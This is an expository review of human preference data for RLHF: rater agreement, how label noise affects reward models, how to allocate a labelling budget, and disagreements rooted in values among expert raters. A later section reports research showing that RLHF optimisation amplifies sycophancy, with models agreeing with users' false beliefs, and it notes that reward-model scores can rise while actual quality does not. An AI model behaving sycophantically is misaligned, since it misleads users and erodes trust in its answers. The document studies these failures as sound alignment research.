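Agreement also falls when the two answers are close in quality. This is the same range restriction that lowered the measured reliability of grant reviewers. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if one answer leads by two points of reward, each rater prefers it with a probability of 88%, and two raters agree 79% of the time. With a lead of one point, they agree 61% of the time, and with half a point 53%, even though the raters are equally careful in all three cases.

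OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time when comparing a model's summary with one written by a person, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model after reinforcement learning. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) describe two pairs from the same data, one on which 22 annotators split 11 to 11 and another on which the vote was unanimous.

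In Meta's tests, agreement was also near the bottom of its range when Llama 2's largest chat model faced ChatGPT, which was about as good, and near the top when one model was clearly better. *Llama 2* also reports that as the models producing the answers improved, annotators marked more and more pairs as nearly tied. Its reward model for helpfulness matched the annotators' choice on 80.7% of pairs marked "significantly better", but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure.

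Bai and colleagues found that their reward model, too, was less accurate when both answers were good. They offer three explanations: good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and two good answers usually have similar scores. Only the last is range restriction. Addressing the first may require more expert raters, because an error in a sophisticated answer can be harder to spot.

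Agreement figures from 2022 may therefore overstate how often labelers would agree when comparing two answers from a strong current model. OpenAI's summary team checked whether its labelers were changing by including comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The labelers' preferences on these pairs stayed roughly constant. If agreement on such pairs holds steady while agreement on new pairs falls, the new answers are probably just closer in quality.

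### An audit of Anthropic's data

Agreement between raters can't show which labels are wrong. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) looked for errors by comparing Anthropic's human preference labels with the preferences of eight high-scoring reward models. All eight models agreed with the human label on 37.1% of pairs, only one to three agreed on 18.7%, and none agreed on 7.1%. At least five models therefore disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. This share was 39% for harmlessness labels and 21% for helpfulness labels.

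Yeh and colleagues then had three annotators examine 160 pairs and explain their judgements. In one pair, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the crowdworker preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog what it needed to one that recommended a dog bed and toys. From the explanations, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability. The first column of percentages covers labels that conflicted with all eight reward models and most annotators. The second covers pairs in which most annotators called both answers bad, and the third covers pairs on which the annotators disagreed.

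| Source of unreliability | Label rejected by all models | Both answers bad | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mislabelling | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good answer | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

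In 94% of the cases where annotators disagreed, the cause was a difference in tastes, criteria or thresholds rather than a plain mistake. Some preferred a direct answer, for example, and others a follow-up question. More raters would measure such a split more accurately but would not remove it. When both answers were bad, raters who had to pick one could only choose arbitrarily, so Yeh and colleagues recommend a "both are bad" option. Wang and colleagues had a similar option for pairs with no valid answer but did not allow ordinary ties.

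The audit may be unreliable because reward models are themselves trained on preference data. Yeh and colleagues call their eight models "gold", but a model that learned to score long answers higher will reject a correct label that favors a short one. They name UltraFeedback as typical training data for such models, and Shen and colleagues describe its rankings as synthetic, so the committee's standard may come partly from another AI model. Eight votes also provide less evidence than eight independent votes would if the models make the same mistakes, as Kohli found with AI judges. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not match true human preferences.

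The human check partly answers this objection, because the three annotators also rejected a label more often when fewer reward models agreed with it. The evidence of error is therefore fairly strong for the 7.1% of labels that no model supported, though the annotators saw only 40 of those pairs. It is much weaker for the next 18.7%, where some models agreed with the crowdworker and the choice in many pairs was a matter of taste. The audit is better evidence that several percent of labels are clearly wrong than that a quarter are.

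Yeh and colleagues also cleaned the data by flipping the labels that no model supported and removing pairs in which both answers were probably bad. With GPT-4o as the judge, a model trained on the cleaned data won or tied 77% of 100 comparisons against one trained on the original data. It correctly predicted 83% of the labels in its test set, compared with 72% for the model trained on the original data. This second result is partly circular, because the committee had also cleaned that test set.

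### Preference raters and peer reviewers

Peer reviewers give scores, while preference raters make choices, so a comparison needs a common scale. One option is to ask how often two judges would agree on which of two items is better. If two reviewers' scores follow a bell curve, r is their single-rater reliability, and each prefers the paper they would score higher, then for two papers drawn at random

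agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the angle in radians. The same formula run backwards turns agreement on choices into a reliability. In the table below, the percentages for reviewers and the reliabilities for preference raters are results of this conversion.

| Judges | Single-rater reliability | Agreement on the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| NIH reviewers, proposals that had already won funding | 0.08 | 53% |
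| Journal reviewers, two pooled averages | 0.23–0.34 | 57–61% |
| NIH reviewers, full range of proposals | 0.34 | 61% |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall preference | 0.36 | 62% |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers | 0.40 | 63% |
| OpenAI's researchers, hardest summaries | 0.45 | 65% |
| OpenAI's summary labelers | 0.64 | 72% |
| OpenAI's contractors, ranked answers | 0.65 | 73% |

On this scale, preference raters agree at least as well as expert reviewers, and OpenAI's raters agree much better. The conversion slightly understates agreement among reviewers, because differences in how harshly they score would not affect a choice between two papers. It also treats all disagreement as part of one smooth spread of opinion, and it doesn't adjust for how much the items in each pair differ. Two random grant proposals may differ more or less than two answers to one prompt.

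The gap probably comes more from the task than from the people. Labelers can easily reject an answer that ignores the question, while a reviewer has to judge whether an unfinished project will matter. Editors may also choose reviewers for their different expertise, whereas OpenAI kept labelers who agreed with its researchers.

Individual peer reviewers are less reliable, but averaging their scores makes up for much of the difference. The average of three NIH reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.61, close to that of a single OpenAI contractor. Anthropic used one rater per pair, with a reliability of 0.40, and would have needed two or three to match the three NIH reviewers.

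## What raters' errors do to a reward model

Most early preference datasets have one rater per pair, so no second vote can correct a mistaken label. Developers rely on the reward model to average out raters' errors, since it learns from thousands of similar pairs and the correct labels should outweigh the mistaken ones. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes this as an implicit assumption of RLHF that training will converge on the true order of the answers even with one label per pair. This holds fairly well for random errors but fails for errors that raters share.

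### Random error

Suppose every pair has a better answer and each rater independently picks the worse one with probability e. A label scores +1 if it favours the better answer and −1 if it favours the worse one. The average score is (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e, whereas error-free labels would average 1. At e = 0.25 the average is 0.5, so errors have halved the signal. The labels still favour the better answer on average for any e below one half.

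Most of what a reward model has to learn is subtler than this. Suppose that when only one of two answers contains a worked example, that answer is the better one 55% of the time. With error-free labels it wins 55% of such pairs, for an average score of 0.10. With e = 0.25 it wins 52.5%, and the average score is 0.05. Chance makes the average of n scores vary by about 1/√n, so the signal is twice the size of that variation after 400 error-free labels or 1,600 noisy ones. Halving the signal has quadrupled the number of labels. In general, the number needed grows by a factor of about

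1 / (1 − 2e)²

which is 1.6 at 10% error, 4 at 25%, 25 at 40% and 100 at 45%.

The reward model uses the same weights for every pair, so it can pool labels from different pairs. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a simple version in which a language model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called features (4,096 of them for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters), and the reward is a weighted sum of these features. Training is a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. A flipped label pushes the weights the wrong way, and correct labels on other pairs push them back.

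Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, prove a similar result for direct preference optimisation. With n labels and d adjustable parameters, their limit on the error of a simplified model is proportional to

(1 / (1 − 2e)) × √(d/n)

To keep this constant as e rises, n must again grow by 1/(1 − 2e)².

A label with error rate e carries (1 − 2e)² times as much information as an error-free label. If errors are independent and all pairs are equally hard, this fraction equals twice the raw agreement rate minus one, which for preference pairs is roughly Cohen's kappa. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed 73% of the time, so each label carries 46% as much information as an error-free one. With Anthropic's 63% agreement, the figure is 26%, and 162,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 42,000 error-free ones.

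Random flips also shrink the gaps between rewards. If answer A leads by two points, error-free raters choose it 88% of the time. Flipping a quarter of their labels reduces that to 69%, so the model learns a lead of only 0.8. A lead of four points shrinks to about 1.05, and no lead can exceed ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. The answers keep their order, but a disastrous answer now scores only slightly below a poor one.

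Ray Chowdhury and colleagues remove this distortion with a corrected penalty:

((1 − e) × penalty for the recorded choice − e × penalty for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2e)

If the model scores A two points above B and raters err a quarter of the time (e = 0.25), the correction changes the penalty for a vote for A from 0.13 to −0.87 and the penalty for a vote for B from 2.13 to 3.13. If A is the better answer, raters choose it three quarters of the time, so the corrected penalty averages 0.13, as it would without errors. The developer has to know e or find it by trial. The correction also doesn't restore the information lost to errors, so training still takes more labels than it would without them.

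### Three new pairs or three votes on one pair

Suppose a developer can afford three more labels and raters are wrong on a quarter of pairs. Labeling three new pairs once each yields 3 × (1 − 2 × 0.25)² = 0.75 units of information. If three raters label the same new pair instead, their majority is wrong 15.6% of the time, so the majority label yields (1 − 2 × 0.156)² = 0.47 units. The three single labels give the model more information, even though the majority label is more reliable than any one of them.

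The Spearman-Brown formula leads to the same conclusion. With (1 − 2e)² as the single-rater reliability, r, it gives the information in the average of K votes on one pair. Dividing by K gives the information per label:

r / (1 + (K − 1)r)

This is largest at K = 1 for any r, because each extra vote on a pair partly repeats information from earlier votes, while a label on a new pair does not.

Differences in difficulty between pairs strengthen the case for rating new pairs instead of collecting more votes on the same ones. If raters always get 46% of the pairs right and guess on the rest, a majority of three is no more accurate than one rater. Three new pairs with one rating each are then worth three times as much as one pair with a majority vote.

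Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, studied the same choice for image classifiers. They prove that one label per image is best on a fixed budget if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, new images cost nothing and the budget is large enough. The proof doesn't cover raters who are wrong a quarter of the time, but in two experiments one label per image also gave the best classifier with much less accurate workers. The first experiment used simulated workers on the ImageNet collection, with a budget of 1.2 million labels and one to nine labels per image. The second used real crowdworkers' labels on MS-COCO, a set of photographs, with a budget of 35,000 labels and one to seven per image. Labelling what a photograph shows is rarely a matter of taste, so the result applies to preference pairs only as far as disagreement between raters comes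 from error.

### When extra votes are the better purchase

These calculations assume that new pairs are free. They nearly are if a language model can write answers to a large stock of prompts, but not if suitable prompts are scarce, as they may be in a specialised branch of medicine. The last column of this table gives the price of an unlabelled pair at which one label per pair and three votes per pair are equally good value.

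| Error rate of one rater | Three new pairs, one label each | One new pair, majority of three | Break-even price of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.92 units | 0.89 units | 4.1 labels |
| 25% | 0.75 units | 0.47 units | 1.2 labels |
| 40% | 0.12 units | 0.09 units | 0.7 labels |

As the error rate approaches one half, the advantage of three new pairs shrinks to a third, and even a modest price for each pair cancels it. Khetan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which repeating labels was worthwhile once workers' accuracy fell below a threshold. In one of their experiments, only a fifth of the simulated workers knew the answers and the rest guessed. A standard method for combining labels then did better with five labels per image than with one, because overlapping labels helped it identify the reliable workers. One label per image was best only with their new algorithm, which estimates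 workers' reliability by comparing their labels with the classifier's predictions. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither method and treats every rater as equally reliable.

Measuring the error rate also requires giving some pairs a second label, but not many. About 840 second labels are enough to estimate 73% agreement to within three percentage points, and they add less than 1% to the cost of labeling 100,000 pairs. Test pairs should get more votes than training pairs. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a perfect reward model will appear to be only 75% accurate, but it would score 90% if each label were the majority vote of five raters.

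If the raters share an error, the developer may do better to buy fewer labels, but from people who can recognise the mistake. A careful rater can also justify a higher price when errors are random, because a label with 10% error is worth 0.64 units, about two and a half times as much as one with 25% error.

### Vote shares as training targets

When three people have judged a pair, the developer can train on the split as well as the winner. Suppose two chose A and one chose B. A bare majority label sets the penalty at −log P(A), which keeps falling as A's lead grows. Using the vote share changes the penalty to

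−(2/3) × log P(A) − (1/3) × log P(B)

which is lowest when P(A) is 2/3, a lead of 0.69 points. A unanimous vote still pushes for a larger lead, so the model can learn to distinguish a narrow win from a clear one. Another way to use the split is to treat every rater's label as a separate training example, as researchers did in some of the experiments for *Diverging Preferences*. This gives the same penalty multiplied by the number of votes.

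Majority labels also exaggerate narrow preferences. If two thirds of all potential raters prefer response A, then in panels of three A gets two thirds of the votes on average but wins 74% of the majorities. A reward model trained on majority labels from many such pairs would learn a reward lead of 1.05 for A, instead of the 0.69 it would learn from individual votes.

If raters err 25% of the time, the share of three votes provides 0.50 units of information, slightly more than the 0.47 from the majority. The gain is larger when pairs differ in difficulty. If raters are always right on 46% of pairs and guess on the rest, the vote share provides 0.33 units and the majority 0.21, because guessing often produces a 2–1 split and the vote share gives such pairs less influence. Collecting one vote on each of three pairs would still provide more information, with 0.75 units in the first case and 0.63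 in the second.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that finer labels reduce the risk of overfitting, provided that the labels for a pair average out to the share of the population that prefers the first answer. Vote shares from randomly chosen raters meet this condition, but majority labels do not. They tested the theory by using a large reward model to simulate the population and generating labels with different numbers of levels. For example, if 80% of the simulated population prefers A, three-level labels are "A is better" 60% of the time and "tie" 40% of the time, which averages 0.8 when a tie counts as half. They then trained two small reward models on these labels and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test that differs from the training data.

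| Training label | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact share of the population | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a tie. On pairs resembling the training data, the finer labels helped by about half a point at most. Real raters may not meet the condition that the simulated ones met by design. Every version used the same number of pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a vote share is worth the cost of the extra votes.

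A single rater can give a finer label by marking the strength of a preference. Liu and colleagues suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer. Raters must then predict other people's preferences, and those who overestimate how widely others share their taste will get it wrong. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) object to developers choosing such numbers by hand. One existing method assigns four strengths of preference probabilities of 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. Meta's Llama 2 team tried training the reward model to score the preferred answer higher by at least 3, 2, 1 or 0 points, depending on the strength. Afsharrad and colleagues instead let the reward model learn how large a lead each strength represents. On new pairs, its predictions were within one level of the rater's mark about 85% of the time. However,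 the learned boundaries between levels are the same for all raters, so the method doesn't correct for differences in how raters use the scale.

### Experiments with flipped labels

An early experiment in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) agrees with the theory. They treated one reward model's preferences as the truth, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, and trained a language model with 770 million parameters by direct preference optimisation. They then measured how often its answers beat the starting model's. Below 30% noise, ten more points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%. The steep drop above 40% makes sense, because going from 40% to 45% error cuts the information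 in each label by three quarters, from 0.04 to 0.01 units.

In a newer experiment, Wu flipped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of about 161,000 human training labels from Anthropic and trained two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. Accuracy on unaltered test labels fell only slightly at first. DeBERTa's fell by 0.9 points with 10% of the labels flipped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. Wu also cites Shen and colleagues, who found that reward models seem to withstand random flips of less than 30% to 40% of labels.

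The rewards changed much sooner. The preferred answer's average lead in reward halved when Wu had flipped 16% of the labels for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. For small leads, the theory predicts this halving at 25%. At 30% flips, DeBERTa ranked 20% of the test pairs in the opposite order from the model trained on unaltered labels.

Errors in the test labels help explain why accuracy fell so little. Wu puts the noise already in Anthropic's data at 10% to 15%, but 63% agreement implies about 24% noise if errors are independent. In that case, a true fall of nearly nine points would appear as 4.5, because a wrong test label counts the model's wrong answer as correct.

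Random errors can also strengthen a bias. The correlation between reward and answer length was 0.16 with unaltered labels, 0.22 with 10% of labels flipped, and 0.29 with 30% flipped. At 50% the labels contain no information, yet the model still tended to score longer answers higher, with a rank correlation of 0.39. Random labels can't teach a preference for length, so the preference must come from the model or the way it was trained. It has more influence on the scores as flips weaken the evidence about quality.

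Wu then used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels flipped, the selected answers were no better than random ones. Yet the damaged model's scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. Wu measured quality with the reward model trained on the unaltered data, so the experiment can't detect mistakes that the original raters shared.

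Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples, yet people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. Raters may also fail to notice when their own choices are flipped. Wu asked 50 people to choose between answers and then, on some trials, showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They objected in only 9% of 200 such cases, and many justified a choice they had never made.

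Researchers still often test new training methods by flipping labels uniformly, for example at rates of 20% and 40% in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026). Real errors are less evenly spread, so Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, give each pair its own probability of a flip. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) attributes more of the disagreement to complex or ambiguous prompts and warns that reward models tend to memorise the wrong patterns in such data. Gao and colleagues found that errors concentrated on close pairs did about as much harm as uniform ones at the same overall rate. When errors are concentrated, though, developers can also leave out the worst pairs.

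### Clear pairs and close pairs

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) tried this on Anthropic's data in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*. They trained a reward model on all the training pairs and used it to measure the gap in reward between the two answers in each pair. They kept the pairs with the largest gaps, trained a second reward model on those, and used that model to train a language model. GPT-4 compared the language model's answers with the ones Anthropic's raters had preferred. The table gives the language model's win rates, with the share of pairs kept in brackets.

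| Language model | Before preference training | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset by gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B | 44.1% | 64.8% | 61.5% (70%) | 69.9% (40%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.1% | 80.1% | 80.5% (40%) | 89.8% (60%) |
| Mistral 7B | 47.1% | 64.3% | 68.8% (60%) | 75.0% (50%) |

These results slightly overstate the benefit of using subsets, because they are the best from the several subset sizes that Lin and colleagues tried. Still, a gain of nearly ten points for Llama 2 on 512 test prompts is too large to be due to chance alone.

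Labels on close pairs were much less accurate. When GPT-4 judged a sample again, it agreed with the original labels on 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, but on less than half in the fifth with the smallest. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives a formula in which label accuracy depends on the rater's ability multiplied by the spread in quality between answers. As this product rises from 2 to 4 to 10, accuracy rises from 73% to 78% to 84%. A developer can therefore get more accurate labels from the same raters by showing them answers that vary more in quality.

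Lin and colleagues' mathematical argument is weaker than their experiment. They compare the training penalty from one label with the penalty averaged over many raters, and conclude that single labels on close pairs distort training. But they assume the single rater always picks the more popular answer. Real raters sometimes pick the other one, and over many pairs these deviations cancel. Lin and colleagues also calculate that measuring the vote share on an evenly split pair to within ten points would take 97 ratings, which they call unaffordable. Such precision on any one pair is unnecessary if the reward model can pool many similar pairs.

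The results for random subsets give another reason to doubt that buying more pairs helps. Discarding 60% of the pairs at random did Llama 2 no harm, so another pair of the same kind would probably have added very little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller set brought almost no improvement. Random error can't explain this, because even if 40% of those labels had been wrong, they would have carried as much information as 480,000 error-free labels. The new pairs may have covered little that the model had not already learned, or their errors may have shared the same bias. In contrast, a model trained on 290,000 curated pairs beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large.

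When Lin and colleagues discarded too many close pairs, however, performance fell again, which they attribute to the reward model learning an overly simple preference. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) recommends the opposite, spending a limited labelling budget on the pairs with the smallest predicted gaps. Its raters were simulated, and its cost estimates assumed all pairs were equally hard to label. A simulated rater may be able to distinguish two nearly equal answers when people can't, which could explain the conflict.

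Wu found that close pairs strongly influence a reward model. Flipping every label on the closest 30% of pairs nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping every label on the clearest 30% left it largely intact. A rater who guesses on close pairs would do less damage than flipping every label, because half of the guesses would be right. Wu's experiment is more like having raters who consistently prefer the slightly worse answer.

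Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, also separated good labels from bad ones, by sorting Anthropic's pairs according to how strongly ten reward models supported the human label. They then trained a new model on each tenth of the data. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two were close to chance. The other tenths were useful, though the top one was not the best. Flipping the labels in the lowest fifth, or replacing them with less certain ones, made those pairs useful too. The models trained on the lowest tenths failed because sorting had grouped together the labels the ten models disagreed with. In the full dataset, correct labels on similar pairs would outweigh many of these.

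### Errors that raters share

If most raters make the same mistake, the correct labels can't outweigh it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analyse how a preference for answers that agree with the user passes from raters to a reward model and then to a language model. In one of their test formats, a user says "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", and X is wrong. One answer agrees with the user and another corrects the mistake.

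Suppose that 60% of raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user, perhaps because it seems more supportive. The reward model learns to score that answer ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points, higher. With only 100 labels, chance might hide this preference, but with 10,000 it would be unmistakable, so more data make the reward model reproduce the raters' mistake more reliably.

The developer then trains the language model to earn a high reward, with a penalty of strength β for moving away from its starting point. The best solution multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.41/β). If the model agreed with mistaken users 30% of the time before training, it will agree 39% of the time with β = 1, 77% with β = 0.2 and 96% with β = 0.1. A modest preference among raters has become almost universal behaviour in the model. (For simplicity, this gives all answers that agree the same reward, and likewise all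 corrections.)

Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers can amplify a reward model's preference for agreement, even if the difference in reward is tiny. If 30% of answers agree with the user, the rest correct the user, and every agreeing answer scores slightly above every correction, the highest-scoring of four answers will agree 76% of the time, because a correction is chosen only if all four are corrections.

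Shapira and colleagues prove that light optimisation makes agreement with a mistake more common if the answers that agree have a higher average reward than the corrections. With heavy optimisation, a few answers with extremely high rewards can decide the outcome. If the original model almost never agrees with the mistake, optimisation has little agreement to amplify.

If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the raters' choices, their overall preference should be measured by the average log-odds of choosing agreement over correction. Suppose 55% of raters prefer agreement in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% do in the tenth, where the mistake is dangerous. The average log-odds is (9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 = −0.11, so the reward model favours correction even though most raters prefer agreement in nine of the ten comparisons.

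For each of many questions containing a mistake, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that optimisation amplifies whatever the reward model scores highly, but weaker evidence that raters caused the higher scores for agreement, because a reward model may also score a false answer highly when it lacks the information to identify it as false.

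A separate analysis of human preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which Shapira and colleagues cite, does implicate raters. They found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues similarly that a reward model can learn the effects of raters' passing states, and that optimisation can then amplify them.

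Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from answers that agree with a mistake to keep them as common as they were before training. In the example above, the deduction would be the full 0.41 points. They have not tested this in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, including implied agreement.

They also suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, because someone who believes the mistake will prefer an answer that confirms it. Anthropic's crowdworkers judged answers to their own prompts. A developer could test this without paying for extra labels by sending half of the pairs to someone who did not write the prompt.

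## When raters disagree because they value different things

Raters make an error when they prefer an answer that confirms a user's false belief. On many prompts, though, the facts don't determine which answer is better, and raters who disagree may each be judging correctly by their own standards. Better raters and larger panels reduce error but don't remove this disagreement, so the developer has to decide whose preference the model should follow.

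Raters who value different things can disagree without either being wrong. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss", and one answer draws on the user's faith while the other offers secular comfort. A religious rater and a secular rater can read both answers carefully, choose differently and each make the same choice again a month later. Other disagreements are plainly errors. If a chatbot tells someone with psychosis that cold plunges will cure it and that they should stop their medication, a rater who marks the answer as accurate has made a mistake.

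Other cases are hard to classify. Suppose a chatbot gives a heavy drinker sensible advice and suggests seeing a doctor, but never mentions that it is an AI. One psychiatrist gives it a high score for being clear about its limits, and another gives it a low one. We can't tell from the scores alone why they disagree. The first psychiatrist may not have noticed the omission, and would change the score if someone pointed it out. Perhaps both noticed, but they disagree about whether a chatbot should remind users that it is an AI. Or they may have read the scoring instructions differently.

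### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) studied disagreements like this one in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*. They wrote messages from imaginary people with mental health problems and collected 90 answers from each of four models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet. Three psychiatrists attended a 90-minute training session and then independently scored all 360 answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight qualities.

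| Quality | Single-rater reliability | Expert A's average | Expert B's average | Expert C's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.09 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm (5 = none) | 0.16 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm (5 = none) | 0.19 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.20 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy | 0.20 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.26 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
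| Practical next steps | 0.27 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.30 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

All eight reliabilities are below 0.4, which is poor by Cicchetti's rule of thumb, and the reliability for boundaries is lower than most large studies of peer review have found. Jafari and colleagues emphasize suicide and self-harm as the topics with the most disagreement, although disagreement was marginally higher for hallucinations than for suicide. Scores differed from each answer's mean by an average of 0.60 points for suicide and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for attention-deficit disorder. The gap between suicide and attention-deficit disorder is statistically significant but small on a five-point scale.

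In interviews after the scoring, each psychiatrist described a different approach. Expert A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Expert B worried about answers that were safe but so cold that the user would close the chat. Expert C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see. Expert C also gave high marks for boundaries only if the answer reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. Few answers did, so Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. Expert A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

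Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203. Jafari and colleagues take this to mean that when one psychiatrist scored an answer high, the others scored it low. But alpha can also be negative when some raters are consistently harsher than others. If three raters give every answer the same fixed scores, 4, 3 and 2, they never rank two answers in opposite orders, yet alpha is about −0.5. This is because two scores for the same answer always differ, while a third of score pairs drawn from the whole dataset come from the same rater and match. The single-rater reliability for boundaries was low but positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended, if anything, to rise and fall together.

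Expert C's severity expressed a position on what a chatbot owes its users. Editors usually treat severity as a nuisance to correct, but correcting for it here would have removed that position. Pairwise choices wouldn't have captured it either, because a rater who must choose between two answers that both lack a reminder can't record that both fall short.

The evidence that the scores reflect three coherent approaches is weaker than Jafari and colleagues suggest. On the two harm scales, 5 means no harm, so Expert C's high scores mean that C saw the least harm. Jafari and colleagues read them as a sign that C saw the most, in keeping with C's strictness elsewhere. The interviews also came after the scoring, and people can give convincing reasons for choices they never made, as many of Wu's participants did. No psychiatrist scored an answer twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement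 was occasion noise. The scoring guide may also have contributed. On boundaries, a 4 required a clear statement of the chatbot's role, and a 2 was for answers that had no disclaimer and strayed into diagnosis or treatment plans. An answer that had no disclaimer but did not stray fits neither description.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that a larger pool of annotators can't resolve this disagreement. They are right that a hundred psychiatrists would probably agree with one another no better than three do, but the average of a larger panel would be more reproducible. Across all eight qualities, single-rater reliability was 0.27, so averaging the ratings of eleven psychiatrists would give a reliability of 0.8. That average may still not be a sensible target. If Expert A rates an answer 4 for boundaries and Expert C rates it 2, the average of 3 corresponds to a partial disclaimer, which neither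 of them asked for.

A larger pool would also show how common each approach is. One of the three psychiatrists insisted on an explicit reminder. Even if the three were a random sample, the true share among all psychiatrists could be anywhere from 1% to 91%.

### The error that more labels can't remove

Suppose a developer wants to know how often a population prefers cautious answers. Each person has some probability p of choosing the cautious answer in a pair, and p varies between people with variance V_people. If J people drawn at random label m pairs each, the variance of the pool's average is

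V_people / J + V_choice / (J × m)

V_choice is the average of p(1 − p), which measures how much one person's choices vary from pair to pair. Collecting more labels per person shrinks only the second term, so shrinking the first requires more people.

If half the population always prefers the cautious answer and the other half never does, V_people is 0.25 and V_choice is zero. The standard error with J raters is then √(0.25/J), or about 11 percentage points with 20 raters and 3.5 with 200, no matter how many pairs each rater labels.

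Less firm preferences give a similar result. If half the population chooses the cautious answer 80% of the time and the other half chooses it 20% of the time, V_people is 0.09 and V_choice is 0.16. With 20 people labeling 10 pairs each, the standard error is 7.3 points. Having the same people label 1,000 pairs each costs a hundred times as much and reduces the error only to 6.7 points. Having 200 people label 10 pairs each costs ten times as much as the original pool and reduces it to 2.3 points.

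The next table applies the first case, an even split between people with firm preferences, to some real pools of raters. Zhang and colleagues report that 115 people contributed to Anthropic's public preference data, 1,500 to PRISM and 3,603 to their own dataset, Community Alignment.

| Pool | People | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Three psychiatrists | 3 | 29 points |
| Anthropic, if all did equal work | 115 | 4.7 points |
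| Anthropic, if 20 people did 80% of the work | 115, equivalent to 31 | 9.0 points |
| PRISM, if all did equal work | 1,500 | 1.3 points |
| Community Alignment, if all did equal work | 3,603 | 0.8 points |

A group of people who do unequal amounts of work is equivalent to a smaller number of equal contributors, calculated as one divided by the sum of the squares of each person's share of the work. In Anthropic's case, 95 of the 115 people raise that number by only 11.

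A small pool can also get the majority wrong. If 60% of a population prefers one kind of answer, 20 people drawn at random will split evenly or favour the other kind 24% of the time. With 200 people this happens less than 1% of the time. All these figures assume random sampling. If all the raters come from one hiring platform, a larger pool gives a better estimate of opinion on that platform, which may differ from opinion among the model's users.

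### One reward model for a divided population

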